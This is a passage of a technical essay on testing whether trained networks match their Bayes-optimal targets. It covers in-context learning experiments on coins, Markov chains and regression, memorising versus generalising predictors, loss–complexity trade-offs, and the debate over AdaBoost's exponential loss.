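The figures are in bits per token, and where there were two runs, they come from the worse one. The four-layer models in the table had the same amount of training as the two-layer ones, so their advantage comes from size. The eight-layer models had four times as many training sequences and a different learning-rate schedule, so the table alone doesn't show that their advantage comes from depth.

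Further runs on the hidden encoding help separate the causes. After 1,024 tokens, the target's regret was 0.038 bits. A rival that ignored rows and columns and treated the 16 tokens as unrelated had a regret of 0.124. The two-layer networks reached 0.143 and 0.134, slightly worse than the rival, so their scores are no evidence that they used the rows and columns. Both eight-layer networks reached 0.040, far below the rival.

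Quadrupling the training of a two-layer network reduced its gap only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits, while doubling the training of an eight-layer network reduced its gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits. Feder and Urbanke conclude that the small networks had run out of capacity and the large ones had not finished learning. Results for four layers depended heavily on the random seed. Two runs that differed only in their seed ended with gaps of 0.069 and 0.019 bits, so a single run could have led to either an optimistic or a pessimistic estimate of what four layers can do.

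The measured gap also depends on the position tested. The eight-layer gap on the hidden encoding was about 0.002 bits after 1,024 tokens but more than 0.02 after 256, so testing only at the end of long sequences would have underestimated the largest gap roughly tenfold. Feder and Urbanke attribute this to early predictions staying close to the prior and late ones close to the observed frequencies, both of which are easy to imitate. In between, the target prediction depends on weighing many assignments that are still plausible.

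### The same measurement under squared loss

For models that predict a number, the corresponding gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the target's. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, call it the Bayes gap and use the identity

average squared error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

Here the error is the distance from the true function, without noise. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains given the examples in the prompt. It is the same for every model, so more training can reduce only the Bayes gap. Reducing the posterior variance takes more examples in the prompt.

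Wakayama and Suzuki trained a 12-layer GPT-2-type model on prompts of input–output pairs. Half the prompts came from linear functions of five inputs, and half from functions that first apply tanh to each input. The exact target has to infer both the kind of function and its coefficients. Across 1,000 test prompts, the gap between the model's predictions and the target's generally shrank as the number or length of training prompts increased. A formula combining number and length accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the gap, compared with 3 per cent or less for formulas using only one. They take this as support for the general trend in their theory, not for its exact exponents.

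After training on 12.8 million prompts, the gap was below 0.01. The model's error also approached that of a predictor given the kind of function in advance, and the two were almost equal after three or four examples. The target's error follows the same pattern, because a few examples are enough to identify the kind of function.

A harder version with three kinds of function shows why the gap between the model's error and the target's needs a reference point. With little noise and one example in the prompt, the model's squared error was 19.15 and the target's was 18.03. With five examples, the errors were 0.156 and 0.109. The absolute difference fell from 1.12 to 0.047, but the relative difference rose from 6 per cent of the target's error to 43 per cent.

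### Four predictions beyond the average loss

A network could have a small average gap and still reach its predictions by a method that fails elsewhere. Feder and Urbanke therefore derived four further predictions from the training sources and tested them with the networks' weights fixed.

For the first, they scrambled the chessboard by giving the 64 squares random new labels, which stayed the same throughout a sequence. The target still reads each label as its old row and column, so it can learn only how rows follow rows and columns follow columns. Its regret approaches

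H(next row | row) + H(next column | column) − H(next square | square)

where H is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the first item when one knows the second. At concentration level 4 this comes to 2.237 bits per token, and no amount of further text removes it. After 1,024 tokens the two-layer network's regret was 2.309. Most of the difference arises because the sequences were finite, since the exact target had reached only 2.299 by then. A general-purpose learner of 64-token chains would have had a regret that kept falling towards zero, so the persistent loss is good evidence that the network was relying on rows and columns. The match was worse earlier on. After 32 tokens the gap was 0.209 bits for two layers and about 0.062 for four.

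The second prediction concerns a source that changes. After 256 tokens, Feder and Urbanke replaced the probabilities for one coordinate or both. Because the target treats rows and columns separately, replacing both should add exactly twice as much regret as replacing one. The network's measured extra regret for one replacement was about 0.173 bits. Doubling it, as the derivation had specified in advance, predicts 0.345 for two, and the measured value was 0.350. Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that handled the two coordinates separately and alike would also show the doubling, so the result supports separate handling but not Bayesian updating in particular. The remaining evidence comes from directly comparing the network's regret with the target's after the change, and these also agreed closely.

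A third test used positions where the current token appeared for the first time, so the sequence contained no example of what follows it. In the shared-base source, the popularity ranking still helps prediction. At concentration level 1 after 64 tokens, the target saved 0.799 bits over a uniform guess, and an eight-layer network saved 0.793. The rival rule used only the overall token counts. After 4 or 16 tokens at level 1, it did about as well as the target, so those inputs could not distinguish the two. At level 8 after 64 tokens, the rule did 0.211 bits worse than the target, and the network did 0.012 bits worse. In the uniform-base source, earlier tokens carry no information about popularity, and the network trained on that source correctly gave almost uniform predictions.

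The last prediction was about copying, which means raising the probability of whatever followed the current token earlier in the sequence. Copying is useful only if the order of the tokens carries information. Feder and Urbanke trained matched pairs of four-layer networks, one on ordinary sequences and one on shuffled sequences with the same token counts, and took the difference in their losses as the value of order. They calculated the same value for the target by comparing it with a Bayesian predictor limited to token frequencies. At level 3 after 64 tokens, the calculated value was 0.262 bits and the measured value was 0.263, each with a standard error of about 0.03. At level 0, where order is useless, looking for it did harm, as expected. After 32 tokens, however, the harm in the networks was 0.061 to 0.067 bits, about twice the calculated 0.031 bits.

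### Where the coin models missed

The networks that matched their targets almost perfectly on familiar coins matched them less closely on an unfamiliar one. Feder and Urbanke tested both coin models on a coin with a bias of 0.4. The two-point target converges to a bias of 0.2, the nearer of its two options, and its regret settles at 0.151 bits. After 256 flips, the network's regret was 0.130 bits.

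The network therefore did better than its target, which is impossible on average for sequences from the training source but possible on other sequences. This is still a mismatch, because the test is whether the network computes the target's predictions. The uniform model's regret, by contrast, matched the exact value of 0.00279 bits.

The likely reason is that the networks were trained on different distributions of head counts. Under the uniform prior, every number of heads from 0 to 256 is equally common. Under the two-point prior, about 102 heads in 256 flips occurs in fewer than one in a billion sequences, and the network trained on only 1.28 million. Its training loss therefore put practically no constraint on its output for such a count.

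Wakayama and Suzuki bound how much the Bayes gap can change when the inputs come from a new distribution but the tasks and the noise stay the same. If the target and the model both respond smoothly to their inputs, the gap changes by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the old and new distributions. This is a reason to expect small shifts in the inputs to do little harm, but the bound doesn't cover a coin with a bias that the prior ruled out.

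### Different posteriors with the same prediction

Aswadi and colleagues object that even perfect agreement in predictions may leave the posterior undetermined. In their example, a model estimates two coefficients from a single case in which their sum was about 1. Under one prior, the posterior is broad and centred on one half for each coefficient. Under another, which favours coefficients near zero, the posterior has the same centre but a different shape. The average difference between the coefficients is 0 under both posteriors, but the differences are concentrated near 0 under the first and in two clusters on either side of 0 under the second.

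Comparing whole distributions instead of averages would catch this case, but it doesn't help with the next flip of a coin, because the probability of heads is the average bias under the posterior. Before any flips, a prior that puts all its weight on a fair coin and the 0.2-or-0.8 prior both give heads a probability of 0.5. They give different probabilities to longer continuations, such as two heads in a row, which has a probability of 0.25 under the first prior and 0.34 under the second.

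Predictive Monte Carlo, the method that Aswadi and colleagues apply to transformers, uses long continuations to recover the whole posterior. It needs only the model's ordinary outputs:

1. Give the model a prompt, such as a few flips. Draw the next flip at random using the model's own probabilities, add it to the sequence, and repeat several hundred times.
2. Calculate the proportion of heads in the completed sequence. This is one sample of the bias.
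3. Start again from the same prompt, many times over, and plot the samples.

The plot approximates the posterior that the model's predictions imply, and an empty prompt gives the implied prior. This works because each long sequence sampled from a Bayesian predictor converges to one bias, and these biases follow the posterior distribution across sequences.

Comparing completed sequences would distinguish the two coin priors even after a single head, when the predicted probability of another head is 0.68 under the two-point prior and 0.67 under the uniform prior. Under the two-point prior, about 80 per cent of the completed sequences would have close to 80 per cent heads, and the rest would have close to 20 per cent. Under the uniform prior, 40 per cent of the sequences would have between 30 and 70 per cent heads, compared with practically none under the two-point prior.

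Aswadi and colleagues tested the method on a transformer trained with the uniform prior, generating 1,000 continuations of 450 flips for each prompt. The recovered prior and posteriors closely followed the exact ones for prompts with a wide range of biases. They then trained networks on urns with 12 kinds of ball, regressions with eight coefficients and Markov chains with ten states, each on a small fixed set of tasks. The recovered priors matched the training tasks, and the recovered posteriors matched the exact ones for prompts from those tasks, though less clearly for the Markov chains. In the urn experiment, the method also detected a shift from memorising to generalising that next-token comparisons at the same prompt length did not detect.

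For regression prompts from outside the training tasks, the recovered posterior matched neither of the two candidates. The network may have departed from both, or the method may have failed. The method assumes that the model's generated sequences eventually behave as if their order carried no information (for Markov chains, no information beyond the transition counts), and a trained network need not satisfy this. Aswadi and colleagues didn't check the assumption and could not say which explanation was right. The method's results are reassuring when they match a known answer but hard to interpret when they don't.

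### From synthetic sources to large models

The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards. Feder and Urbanke's largest had 26 million parameters and a vocabulary of 64 tokens. They also warn that matching the target's loss does not show that a network computes a posterior internally, which has to be tested by probing its representations.

For language models, the lack of a computable target is probably a bigger obstacle than size. Nobody can write down the source of natural text or its prior, so nobody can calculate the predictions a model should match. Feder and Urbanke suggest that their four tests have counterparts in language. For example, a model should continue to incur extra loss on unfamiliar kinds of text however long the prompt is. They have not tested this, and they expect the correspondence to fail where the training text does not behave like fresh draws from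 a stable family of sources. Aswadi and colleagues likewise say that nobody knows whether predictive Monte Carlo transfers directly to language models.

TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from small tables of data, is an intermediate case because it is in practical use but its developers trained it on data sets sampled from a prior they specified. Even so, Aswadi and colleagues report that checks have shown departures from the conditions for predictive Monte Carlo in some cases, and that the question would have taken too much computation to settle in others.

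Another option is to give a language model a small problem with a known answer. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) puts biased coin flips in the prompt and compares the model's estimates with Bayesian updates. *BayesBench* (2026) shows models 100 flips, one per turn, from coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and compares their predictions with the uniform-prior target. The predictions usually move in the right direction, more clearly in larger models. But smaller models often stay too close to 0.5, and larger ones frequently go too far towards 0 or 1.

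These errors are harder to interpret than a gap in a synthetic experiment, because nothing in a language model's training makes the uniform prior correct. Most coins in ordinary text are fair. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the uniform-prior target for the probability of heads is 0.75, but a prior equivalent to having already seen 50 heads and 50 tails gives 0.63. A model whose predictions stay near 0.5 may therefore be close to the best prediction for a different prior. The larger models' overconfidence is harder to explain this way, since a prior would have to almost rule out biases near 0.75 to justify a prediction near 1 after those flips. Consistency tests can check whether a model's successive predictions could come from any prior at all, without anyone having to guess which one.

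## Accounting for departures from the target

When a trained model misses its target, it may do so systematically, and sometimes its behavior matches the best solution to a different problem. The best-known case is in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of up to 16 input–output pairs. One task, a list of eight coefficients, determined the outputs in each sequence, apart from some noise, and the transformer had to predict each output from the pairs before it. The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks from a Gaussian distribution, trained only on fresh sequences from those tasks, and tested the transformers on both those tasks and new ones.

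Two Bayesian predictors serve as reference points. The memorising predictor's prior gives equal probability to each training task and none to anything else. It estimates the coefficients by averaging those of the training tasks, with weights proportional to exp(−*E*/2σ²), where *E* is a task's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the noise variance. The generalising predictor's prior is the whole Gaussian distribution. For this problem, it is the same as ridge regression, which fits the examples while penalising large coefficients.

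Suppose tasks have a single coefficient, the noise variance is 0.25, and the only training tasks have coefficients −1 and 2. A new task has a coefficient of 1, and the prompt contains one example, with input 1 and output 1. The memorising predictor estimates 1.99, because 2 fits the example much better than −1. Ridge regression estimates 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. After four such examples the estimates are 2.00 and 0.94, and further examples bring only ridge regression closer to the true coefficient.

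The memorising predictor is the target, because it has the lowest possible average loss on sequences from the training tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers matched it and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks they moved away from it and towards ridge regression, which made them much better on new tasks but left their training loss above the minimum. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, extra training sequences moved the transformers away from ridge regression, as one would expect if more data closed the gap. Above the threshold, however, extra sequences moved them closer to it.

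Raventós and colleagues checked three simple explanations. The transformers might have stored the tasks imprecisely, so the researchers blurred each task in the memorising predictor's prior, choosing the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformers still did better than this predictor. Training might have stopped too soon, but quadrupling the training of a smaller transformer didn't change its threshold. The training tasks might have become so dense that the memorising predictor coincided with ridge regression. But with about a million tasks, the memorising predictor fell further behind ridge regression as the number of coefficients rose from 8 to 32, while the transformers stayed close to it.

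A network can also approach the generalising predictor and then leave it, which is called transient generalisation. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on a similar problem. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and then turned towards the memorising predictor, so their loss on new tasks fell and later rose. With 362 or more tasks, they approached ridge regression and stayed there. Aswadi and colleagues also found transient generalisation in the posteriors they recovered from transformers, with 32 tasks for regression and urns and 8 for Markov chains.

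### Adding the learner's limits to the problem

Resource-rational analysis grew out of Anderson's rational analysis. It looks for the best solution given the learner's limits, so behavior that departs from one target may still be optimal under those limits. *Decision, Inference, and Information* traces the idea to Herbert Simon's bounded rationality and describes agents that weigh expected benefit against the computation or information they use. A limit can be a fixed maximum, such as a maximum number of weights, or a penalty that grows with the amount used. *A resource-rational theory of set size effects in human visual working memory* uses such a penalty to explain why people remember each object less well when there are more to remember.

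The learner also has to be able to find the constrained optimum. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that the problem evolution would have to solve to make minds resource-rational is itself intractable, roughly meaning that no feasible method solves it in general. The same question of feasibility arises for gradient descent.

### Loss against complexity

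*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of analysis to small transformers in three settings, each with its own memorising and generalising predictors.

| Setting | One task | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | An urn with its own mix of ball types | Average of the training urns, weighted by fit to the prompt | Count of each ball type in the prompt, plus one |
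| Linear regression | A list of coefficients | Average of the training lists, weighted by fit to the prompt | Ridge regression |
| Classification | An item with a label of 0 or 1 | Labels of the training items most like the final item | Labels of the prompt's items most like the final item |

In classification, the prompt shows noisy versions of several items with their labels. It ends with another noisy version of one of those items, and the network must predict its label.

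The researchers trained networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks. They then modelled each network's prediction, at each stage of training, as a mixture:

prediction = *p* × memorising prediction + (1 − *p*) × generalising prediction

Here *p* is the posterior probability of the memorising predictor, given the training so far. The two predictors are thus rival hypotheses, and the training data are the evidence for one or the other. The log-odds of the memorising predictor are

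log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = γ*N*^(1−α) Δ*L* − *C*

where *N* is the number of training steps, Δ*L* is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks, and *C* is a penalty for its extra complexity.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule and two assumptions about networks. Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds after seeing data equal the log-odds beforehand plus the logarithm of how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. For an ideal learner, each sequence would add Δ*L* on average, so the evidence would grow in proportion to *N*. Networks learn less efficiently. Their loss typically falls towards its final value as *A*/*N*^α, where *A* is a constant, so Wurgaft and colleagues replace *N* with an effective amount of training, γ*N*^(1−α).

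The other assumption is a simplicity bias, an inductive bias towards simple functions. Before training, the probability of a predictor is proportional to 2^(−*K*^β), where *K* is the length of the shortest program that implements it. This gives

*C* = log 2 × (*K*ₘ^β − *K*ᵍ^β)

with *K*ₘ for the memorising predictor and *K*ᵍ for the generalising one. Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, so the researchers wrote each predictor in Python, bundled the code with any data it needed, and measured the size of the compressed file. The memorising predictor's file has to contain every training task, so it grows with the number of tasks.

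Fitting the formula to the networks' predictions gives the other three numbers. α sets how quickly the returns from further training diminish, β sets how much extra file size counts, and γ sets the scale of the evidence.

Suppose α is 0.5, so that the evidence grows as the square root of the number of steps, and γΔ*L* is 0.1. With a penalty of 20, the odds are even when 0.1 × √*N* = 20, which happens after 40,000 steps. Doubling the penalty to 40 quadruples the number of steps to 160,000.

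| Training steps | Loss term | *p* with a penalty of 20 | *p* with a penalty of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.00005 | Almost 0 |
| 40,000 | 20 | 0.5 | Almost 0 |
| 90,000 | 30 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| 160,000 | 40 | Almost 1 | 0.5 |

In general, the crossover comes at

*N*\* = (*C*/(γΔ*L*))^(1/(1−α))

Adding tasks raises the penalty. It also shrinks the loss advantage, because the memorising predictor comes to resemble the generalising one. If the penalty doubled and the loss advantage halved, the crossover in the example would move from 40,000 steps to 640,000. If training ended at 100,000 steps, the network would appear to have settled permanently on ridge regression. The formula therefore explains both transient generalisation and the apparent threshold in the number of tasks.

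### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three numbers on 80 per cent of the combinations of task number and training time, and held out the rest for checking. They repeated this for 72 sets of training runs, varying the prompt length, the dimension of the tasks and the width of the network. The average R², the share of variance that the formula accounts for, was 0.97 in regression. Average agreement with the networks was 0.92 in classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 in balls and urns. Fitting a separate mixing weight for every combination would often have required more than 900 parameters per set of runs. The fit covers only prompts from the training tasks and leaves out the start of training, when neither predictor describes the network well.

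The formula also led to new predictions that networks should switch quickly once the odds are nearly even, and that the time to memorisation should grow faster than the number of tasks. Both predictions held in the balls-and-urns setting. To check the timing, the researchers trained one network on 256 tasks for 2 million steps and another on 512 tasks for 10 million. Both networks memorised more slowly than the formula predicted.

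Another misfit is that *p* often levelled off before reaching 1 in networks trained with a constant learning rate, although it should eventually reach 1 as long as the memorising predictor has a lower loss. Lowering the learning rate during training brought some networks closer to the predicted curve. In regression, this worked when the learning rate took 500 steps to build up at the start of training and failed when it took 5,000. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't account for the levelling off.

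### Where a preference for simplicity could come from

Carroll and colleagues also explain transient generalisation by a trade-off between loss and complexity, but with a different formula. They take it from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights can give the same function. To leading order, the log-odds of the memorising solution after *n* samples are

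*n* × (its loss advantage) − log *n* × (its extra complexity)

Complexity is measured by the local learning coefficient, a kind of effective parameter count estimated from how much the loss rises when the weights move a little. With a loss advantage of 0.001 and an extra complexity of 20, the odds are even after about 248,000 samples. Doubling the extra complexity slightly more than doubles this, to about 527,000. In the square-root example above, the increase was fourfold, so the two formulas could give different predictions about timing. However, Carroll and colleagues use theirs only qualitatively, because it describes Bayesian inference and their networks learned by gradient descent.

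Carroll and colleagues' measurements partly support the explanation. The complexity of networks that had memorised rose with the number of tasks, and it passed the complexity of the ridge solution at about the number of tasks where transient generalisation began. But it stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, which suggests that the networks had memorised the tasks incompletely. The theory also implies that memorisation should always eventually replace ridge regression, and Carroll and colleagues could not determine why it didn't with 362 or more tasks.

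Sometimes explaining a preference for simplicity requires no added limit, because the target already has that preference. Suppose half the training sequences come from a fair coin and half from coins with random biases, all equally likely. A particular sequence with five heads in ten flips has a probability of 1/1,024 under the fair coin and 1/2,772 under the random ones. Some of the random coins are almost exactly fair, but as a group they put more of their probability on sequences with mostly heads or mostly tails. The posterior probability of the fair coin is therefore 0.73, up from a prior of 0.5.

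Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (*In-Context Occam's Razor*, 2025) found this preference in transformers. They trained transformers on two kinds of Markov chain, one in which the next token depends on the last token, and one in which it depends on the last three. A three-token chain can reproduce any one-token chain, so the more complex kind can always fit. Yet the trained network used the statistics of token pairs when the prompt came from a one-token chain, and used longer patterns only for three-token chains. They also gave GPT-4 examples that fitted both copying the first bit and taking a majority vote of three other bits, and it consistently copied the first bit. Their Bayesian explanation can't account for the regression result, where the target is the memorising predictor itself.

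A limit on which predictors a network can reach could also be enough to explain a departure from the target. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares four predictors for Markov chains. Two memorise and two generalise, and each pair has one predictor based on token frequencies and one based on transitions between tokens. As the training data become more diverse, the memorising predictor based on frequencies gets worse, until the generalising predictor based on transitions has a lower loss even on training sequences. The memorising predictor based on transitions would do better still, but if a network can't reach it, the difference in loss between the other two is enough to explain why the network generalises, without a complexity penalty.

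### An unfinished version of the target

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve two competing predictors. They analysed kernel regression, a method whose features stay fixed during training. On the regression problem, it learns the memorising predictor in stages, starting with the average of the training tasks. It then learns a term that multiplies each output in the prompt by its input and adds the results, which approximates ridge regression when prompts are long. Finally, it learns terms that depend on finer details of the training tasks, and these produce memorisation. A learner partway to the target therefore roughly implements ridge regression. This also explains why an underfitted network resembles ridge regression rather than one of the many other functions with a similar loss.

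The accounts differ on what should delay memorisation. Wurgaft and colleagues point to the number of tasks, because each task adds to the file. Turnbull and Simon point instead to how far the set of tasks departs from a Gaussian shape, and large random sets tend to depart less.

Turnbull and Simon tested this by training 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks. The sets had the same mean and spread but differed in excess kurtosis, a measure of non-Gaussian shape based on fourth powers. The network trained on ordinary random tasks began to memorise first. A symmetric set with 30 per cent of the usual excess kurtosis delayed memorisation, and the network trained on a symmetric set with none kept generalising throughout training. The two symmetric sets would probably compress to about the same size, so file size poorly explains why those networks differed. A simplicity bias still fits the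 results if simplicity means a low-degree polynomial instead of a small file. But the theory covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs, and nobody has shown that the same staging occurs in language.

### Whether the behaviour is Bayesian

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above their threshold non-Bayesian because it departs from the best predictor for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether it is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. The generalising predictor is Bayes-optimal for the Gaussian distribution, and a learner with a strong enough prior for simplicity could rationally choose it after seeing only the training tasks. Much of this disagreement is about which prior to use. Wakayama and Suzuki's Bayes gap also depends on this choice, since a network close to ridge regression has a small gap under the Gaussian prior and a larger one under the prior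 on the training tasks.

Part of the dispute is factual. Wurgaft and colleagues say they have refuted the claim that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. They use a relative distance,

½ × [1 + (distance to generalising − distance to memorising)/(distance between the two)]

which is 0 for a perfect generaliser and 1 for a perfect memoriser. Suppose the two predictors are 0.25 apart, and training reduces a network's distance to the generalising predictor from 0.10 to 0.08 and its distance to the memorising predictor from 0.30 to 0.20. The relative distance rises from 0.10 to 0.26, so the network has moved towards memorisation on this measure while also getting closer to ridge regression. Both descriptions are correct. The refutation also rests on networks trained with 256 and 512 tasks, far fewer than the 16,384 or more at which Raventós and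 colleagues saw the reversal in a larger network, so it leaves open what happens there.

The mixture formula is only partly Bayesian, because its weight *p* depends on the training but is the same for every prompt. A fully Bayesian learner unsure which predictor to use would also take the prompt into account, and would shift sharply towards the generalising predictor if the prompt fitted none of the training tasks. Tests on new tasks could show whether networks do this, but Wurgaft and colleagues have so far modelled only prompts from the training tasks. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models, treating their outputs as inference over hidden concepts.

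### Evidence that a limit is real

One can make any behaviour optimal with enough freedom to choose the limits. Suppose the journey model from the first section predicts 25 minutes instead of 30. If we add a penalty of 10 per predicted minute to the squared loss, the average total for a prediction *w* is (*w* − 30)² + 400 + 10*w*, which is lowest at 25. A penalty of 20 per minute would make 20 minutes optimal. Unless there is separate evidence for the penalty, adding it only restates the error.

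The limits in the mixture formula are less arbitrary, since both draw on earlier findings about networks and the same three parameters have to fit many training runs. But β can compensate for some errors in the complexity measure, and the held-out cases come from the same grid as the fitted ones. Worryingly, Wurgaft and colleagues also multiplied the file size of the generalising predictor's code by five because, in three classification conditions, networks trained on few tasks memorised more than the formula predicted. They explain that the code's length may understate how hard it is for a transformer to copy a label from the prompt. That is plausible, but they did not measure the difficulty separately.

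A real limit should be measurable without using the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The local learning coefficient comes closer to this than β does, because it is calculated from the loss around a network's weights rather than fitted to the network's choice of predictor. The coefficient stops rising beyond 32 tasks, which is informative because nobody could adjust it to fit the behaviour.

Changing the limit should also change the behaviour in the expected direction. When Raventós and colleagues made a small transformer deeper or wider, its threshold rose, so it kept memorising with larger sets of tasks. Widening their larger transformer had no effect, so width probably wasn't limiting that network. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold, as a tighter limit on complexity should. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise found that wider networks memorised more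 and that the fitted β fell exponentially with width. They fitted β separately at each width, so they didn't test whether this trend predicts β at a new width. A stronger test would use the curve to predict β for a new width, and from that the time to memorisation, before training the network.

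## Recognising when the target predicts the wrong behaviour

A derivation can be correct and still give a target that predicts the wrong behaviour. A limit on complexity could largely explain the mismatch for the transformers in the regression experiments. Diffusion models and AdaBoost, a classification method, are harder cases. AdaBoost's objective turned out to have little connection with its accuracy, which was the behaviour people wanted to explain. A diffusion model's objective determines what the model should generate, but a model that fully achieved that objective could only copy its training images.

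### AdaBoost and the exponential loss

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced AdaBoost in 1996. It combines many simple classifiers, usually decision trees, into one accurate classifier. A decision tree sorts cases into groups by asking a series of questions about their inputs, then gives each group a label, +1 or −1. A stump is a tree with only one question. Mease and Wyner (2008), in *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting*, give the algorithm in this form:

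1. Give each of the *n* training examples a weight of 1/*n*, and set the score *F*(*x*) to 0 for every input.
2. Fit a tree *g* to the weighted examples. Let ε be the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
3. Add α*g*(*x*) to *F*(*x*), where α = ½ log((1 − ε)/ε).
4. Multiply the weights of the wrong examples by exp(α) and the weights of the others by exp(−α), then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
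5. Return to step 2, often for 1,000 rounds. The final classifier predicts +1 where *F* is positive and −1 elsewhere.

If the first tree gets two of ten examples wrong, ε is 0.2, α is 0.69 and exp(α) is 2. The weights of the two wrong examples rise from 0.1 to 0.2, and the others fall to 0.05. After rescaling, the two wrong examples have half the total weight, so they have far more influence on the next tree.

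These steps are defined without a loss, but in 2000 the statisticians Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani showed that each round lowers the exponential loss. This is the average of exp(−*yF*(*x*)) over the training examples, where *y* is the label. Here, eight of the ten examples now have a loss of ½ and the other two have a loss of 2, so the average has fallen from 1 to 0.8.

The target follows in the usual way. If a fraction *p* of the cases with some input have the label +1, their average loss is

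*p* exp(−*F*) + (1 − *p*) exp(*F*)

The slope is zero where exp(2*F*) = *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives

*F*\* = ½ log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

This is half the log-odds of the label +1. It is 1.10 when *p* is 0.9 and 0 when *p* is 0.5. Solving for *p* gives 1/(1 + exp(−2*F*)), so AdaBoost's score should also give an estimate of *p*. On this view, AdaBoost is related to logistic regression, a standard method for fitting log-odds.

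### Testing the advice

The statistical view of boosting produced much practical advice. Mease and Wyner tested this advice on simulated data. Each run had 200 training examples, each with 20 inputs between 0 and 1. The correct label was +1 if the first five inputs added up to more than 2.5, and −1 otherwise. Each label had a 10 per cent chance of being flipped, so no classifier could have an expected error below 10 per cent on new data. They repeated each comparison 100 times, with 1,000 rounds of boosting.

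| Advice | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use stumps if the best rule adds up separate effects of the inputs | Larger trees fit interactions that aren't there | Trees with eight groups had a lower error in 96 runs |
| Use LogitBoost, a version with log loss, on noisy data | Log loss penalises large mistakes less | LogitBoost had a higher error in 96 runs |
| Shrink each step to a tenth of its size | Slower fitting gives higher accuracy | Shrinking raised the error in 95 runs |
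| Put at least 15 examples in each group | Restricted trees fit less noise | The restriction raised the error in 67 runs |

The average differences were about 3 percentage points for the first two comparisons, 2 for shrinking and half a point for the restriction on groups. Without the flipped labels, stumps beat the larger trees in 81 of 100 runs. So the larger trees had the advantage on the noisy data, where the advice was to use smaller ones.

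Much of the advice was meant to prevent overfitting, in which a classifier fits the noise in its training data and does worse on new data. A common precaution was to stop training when the exponential loss on held-out examples began to rise. In the simulation this loss rose from the start, so the rule would have stopped AdaBoost after one round. Yet with the larger trees, the classification error was lowest after all 1,000 rounds.

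The probability estimates were very poor. The true probabilities were all 0.1 or 0.9, but after ten rounds nearly every estimate was below 0.01 or above 0.99.

A second simulation, in which the label depended on stripes along a single input, gave mostly similar results, except that shrinking lowered the error at 1,000 rounds and raised it only later.

### What the replies settled

In one of six replies published alongside Mease and Wyner's paper, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani objected that much of the advice did not follow from their view, which did not require smaller trees for noisier data or a stopping rule based on the exponential loss. They had also attributed boosting's success to its flexible set of trees and its gradual fitting, as well as to the loss. When they reran the first simulation with other software, stumps with shrunken steps had the lowest error. With 2,000 training examples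 instead of 200, the advantage of the larger trees disappeared.

Peter Bühlmann and Bin Yu identified a mistake in how people had applied the target. A sum of stumps can equal half the log-odds only if the log-odds are additive, meaning that they are a sum of separate effects, one for each input. In the first simulation, the boundary between the labels is additive but the log-odds are not, because they jump from −2.2 to 2.2 when the total of the five inputs passes 2.5. When Bühlmann and Yu built a simulation with additive log-odds, stumps did better than larger trees. This corrects the advice, but it can't be the whole explanation. In Mease and Wyner's second simulation, the log-odds are additive because they depend on only one input, and the larger trees still did better in 93 of 100 runs.

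At least one of the contrary results came from a numerical fault. Kristin Bennett reran the comparison with LogitBoost on the second simulation and found that its steps became too large after about 375 rounds, when the training loss was already tiny. Its error on new data got worse from that point. When both algorithms stopped at the same very low training loss, she found no evidence that LogitBoost overfitted. A different step size could fix the fault, so LogitBoost's poor result is weak evidence about log loss.

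Freund and Schapire replied that minimising the exponential loss shows only that a classifier fits the training set. Suppose a classifier gets every training label right, and *yF* is 0.5 for some example. The loss on that example is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. Multiplying *F* by 10 reduces the loss to 0.007 without changing any prediction. For any classifier that fits the training labels, scaling up *F* can therefore bring the exponential loss as close to zero as one likes, however badly the classifier does on new data.

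Half the log-odds is the population optimum of the exponential loss. On a training set that the trees can fit perfectly, however, the loss keeps falling as the scores grow without limit, and infinite scores correspond to probabilities of 0 and 1. The loss therefore explains the extreme probability estimates if one uses the empirical optimum, but it does not explain the accuracy, which depends only on the sign of *F*. As Freund and Schapire point out, if the true probability is 0.2, an estimate can be wrong by almost 0.3 and still give the right label.

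In an earlier experiment, which Andreas Buja and Werner Stuetzle describe in their reply, Wyner doubled the size of every AdaBoost step. In the ten-example case, the eight correct examples then have a loss of ¼ and the two mistakes have a loss of 4, so the average stays at 1. The same cancellation happens in every round, whatever ε is, so the exponential loss never fell. The classifier was still as accurate on average as ordinary AdaBoost.

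### Fitting the noise without spreading it

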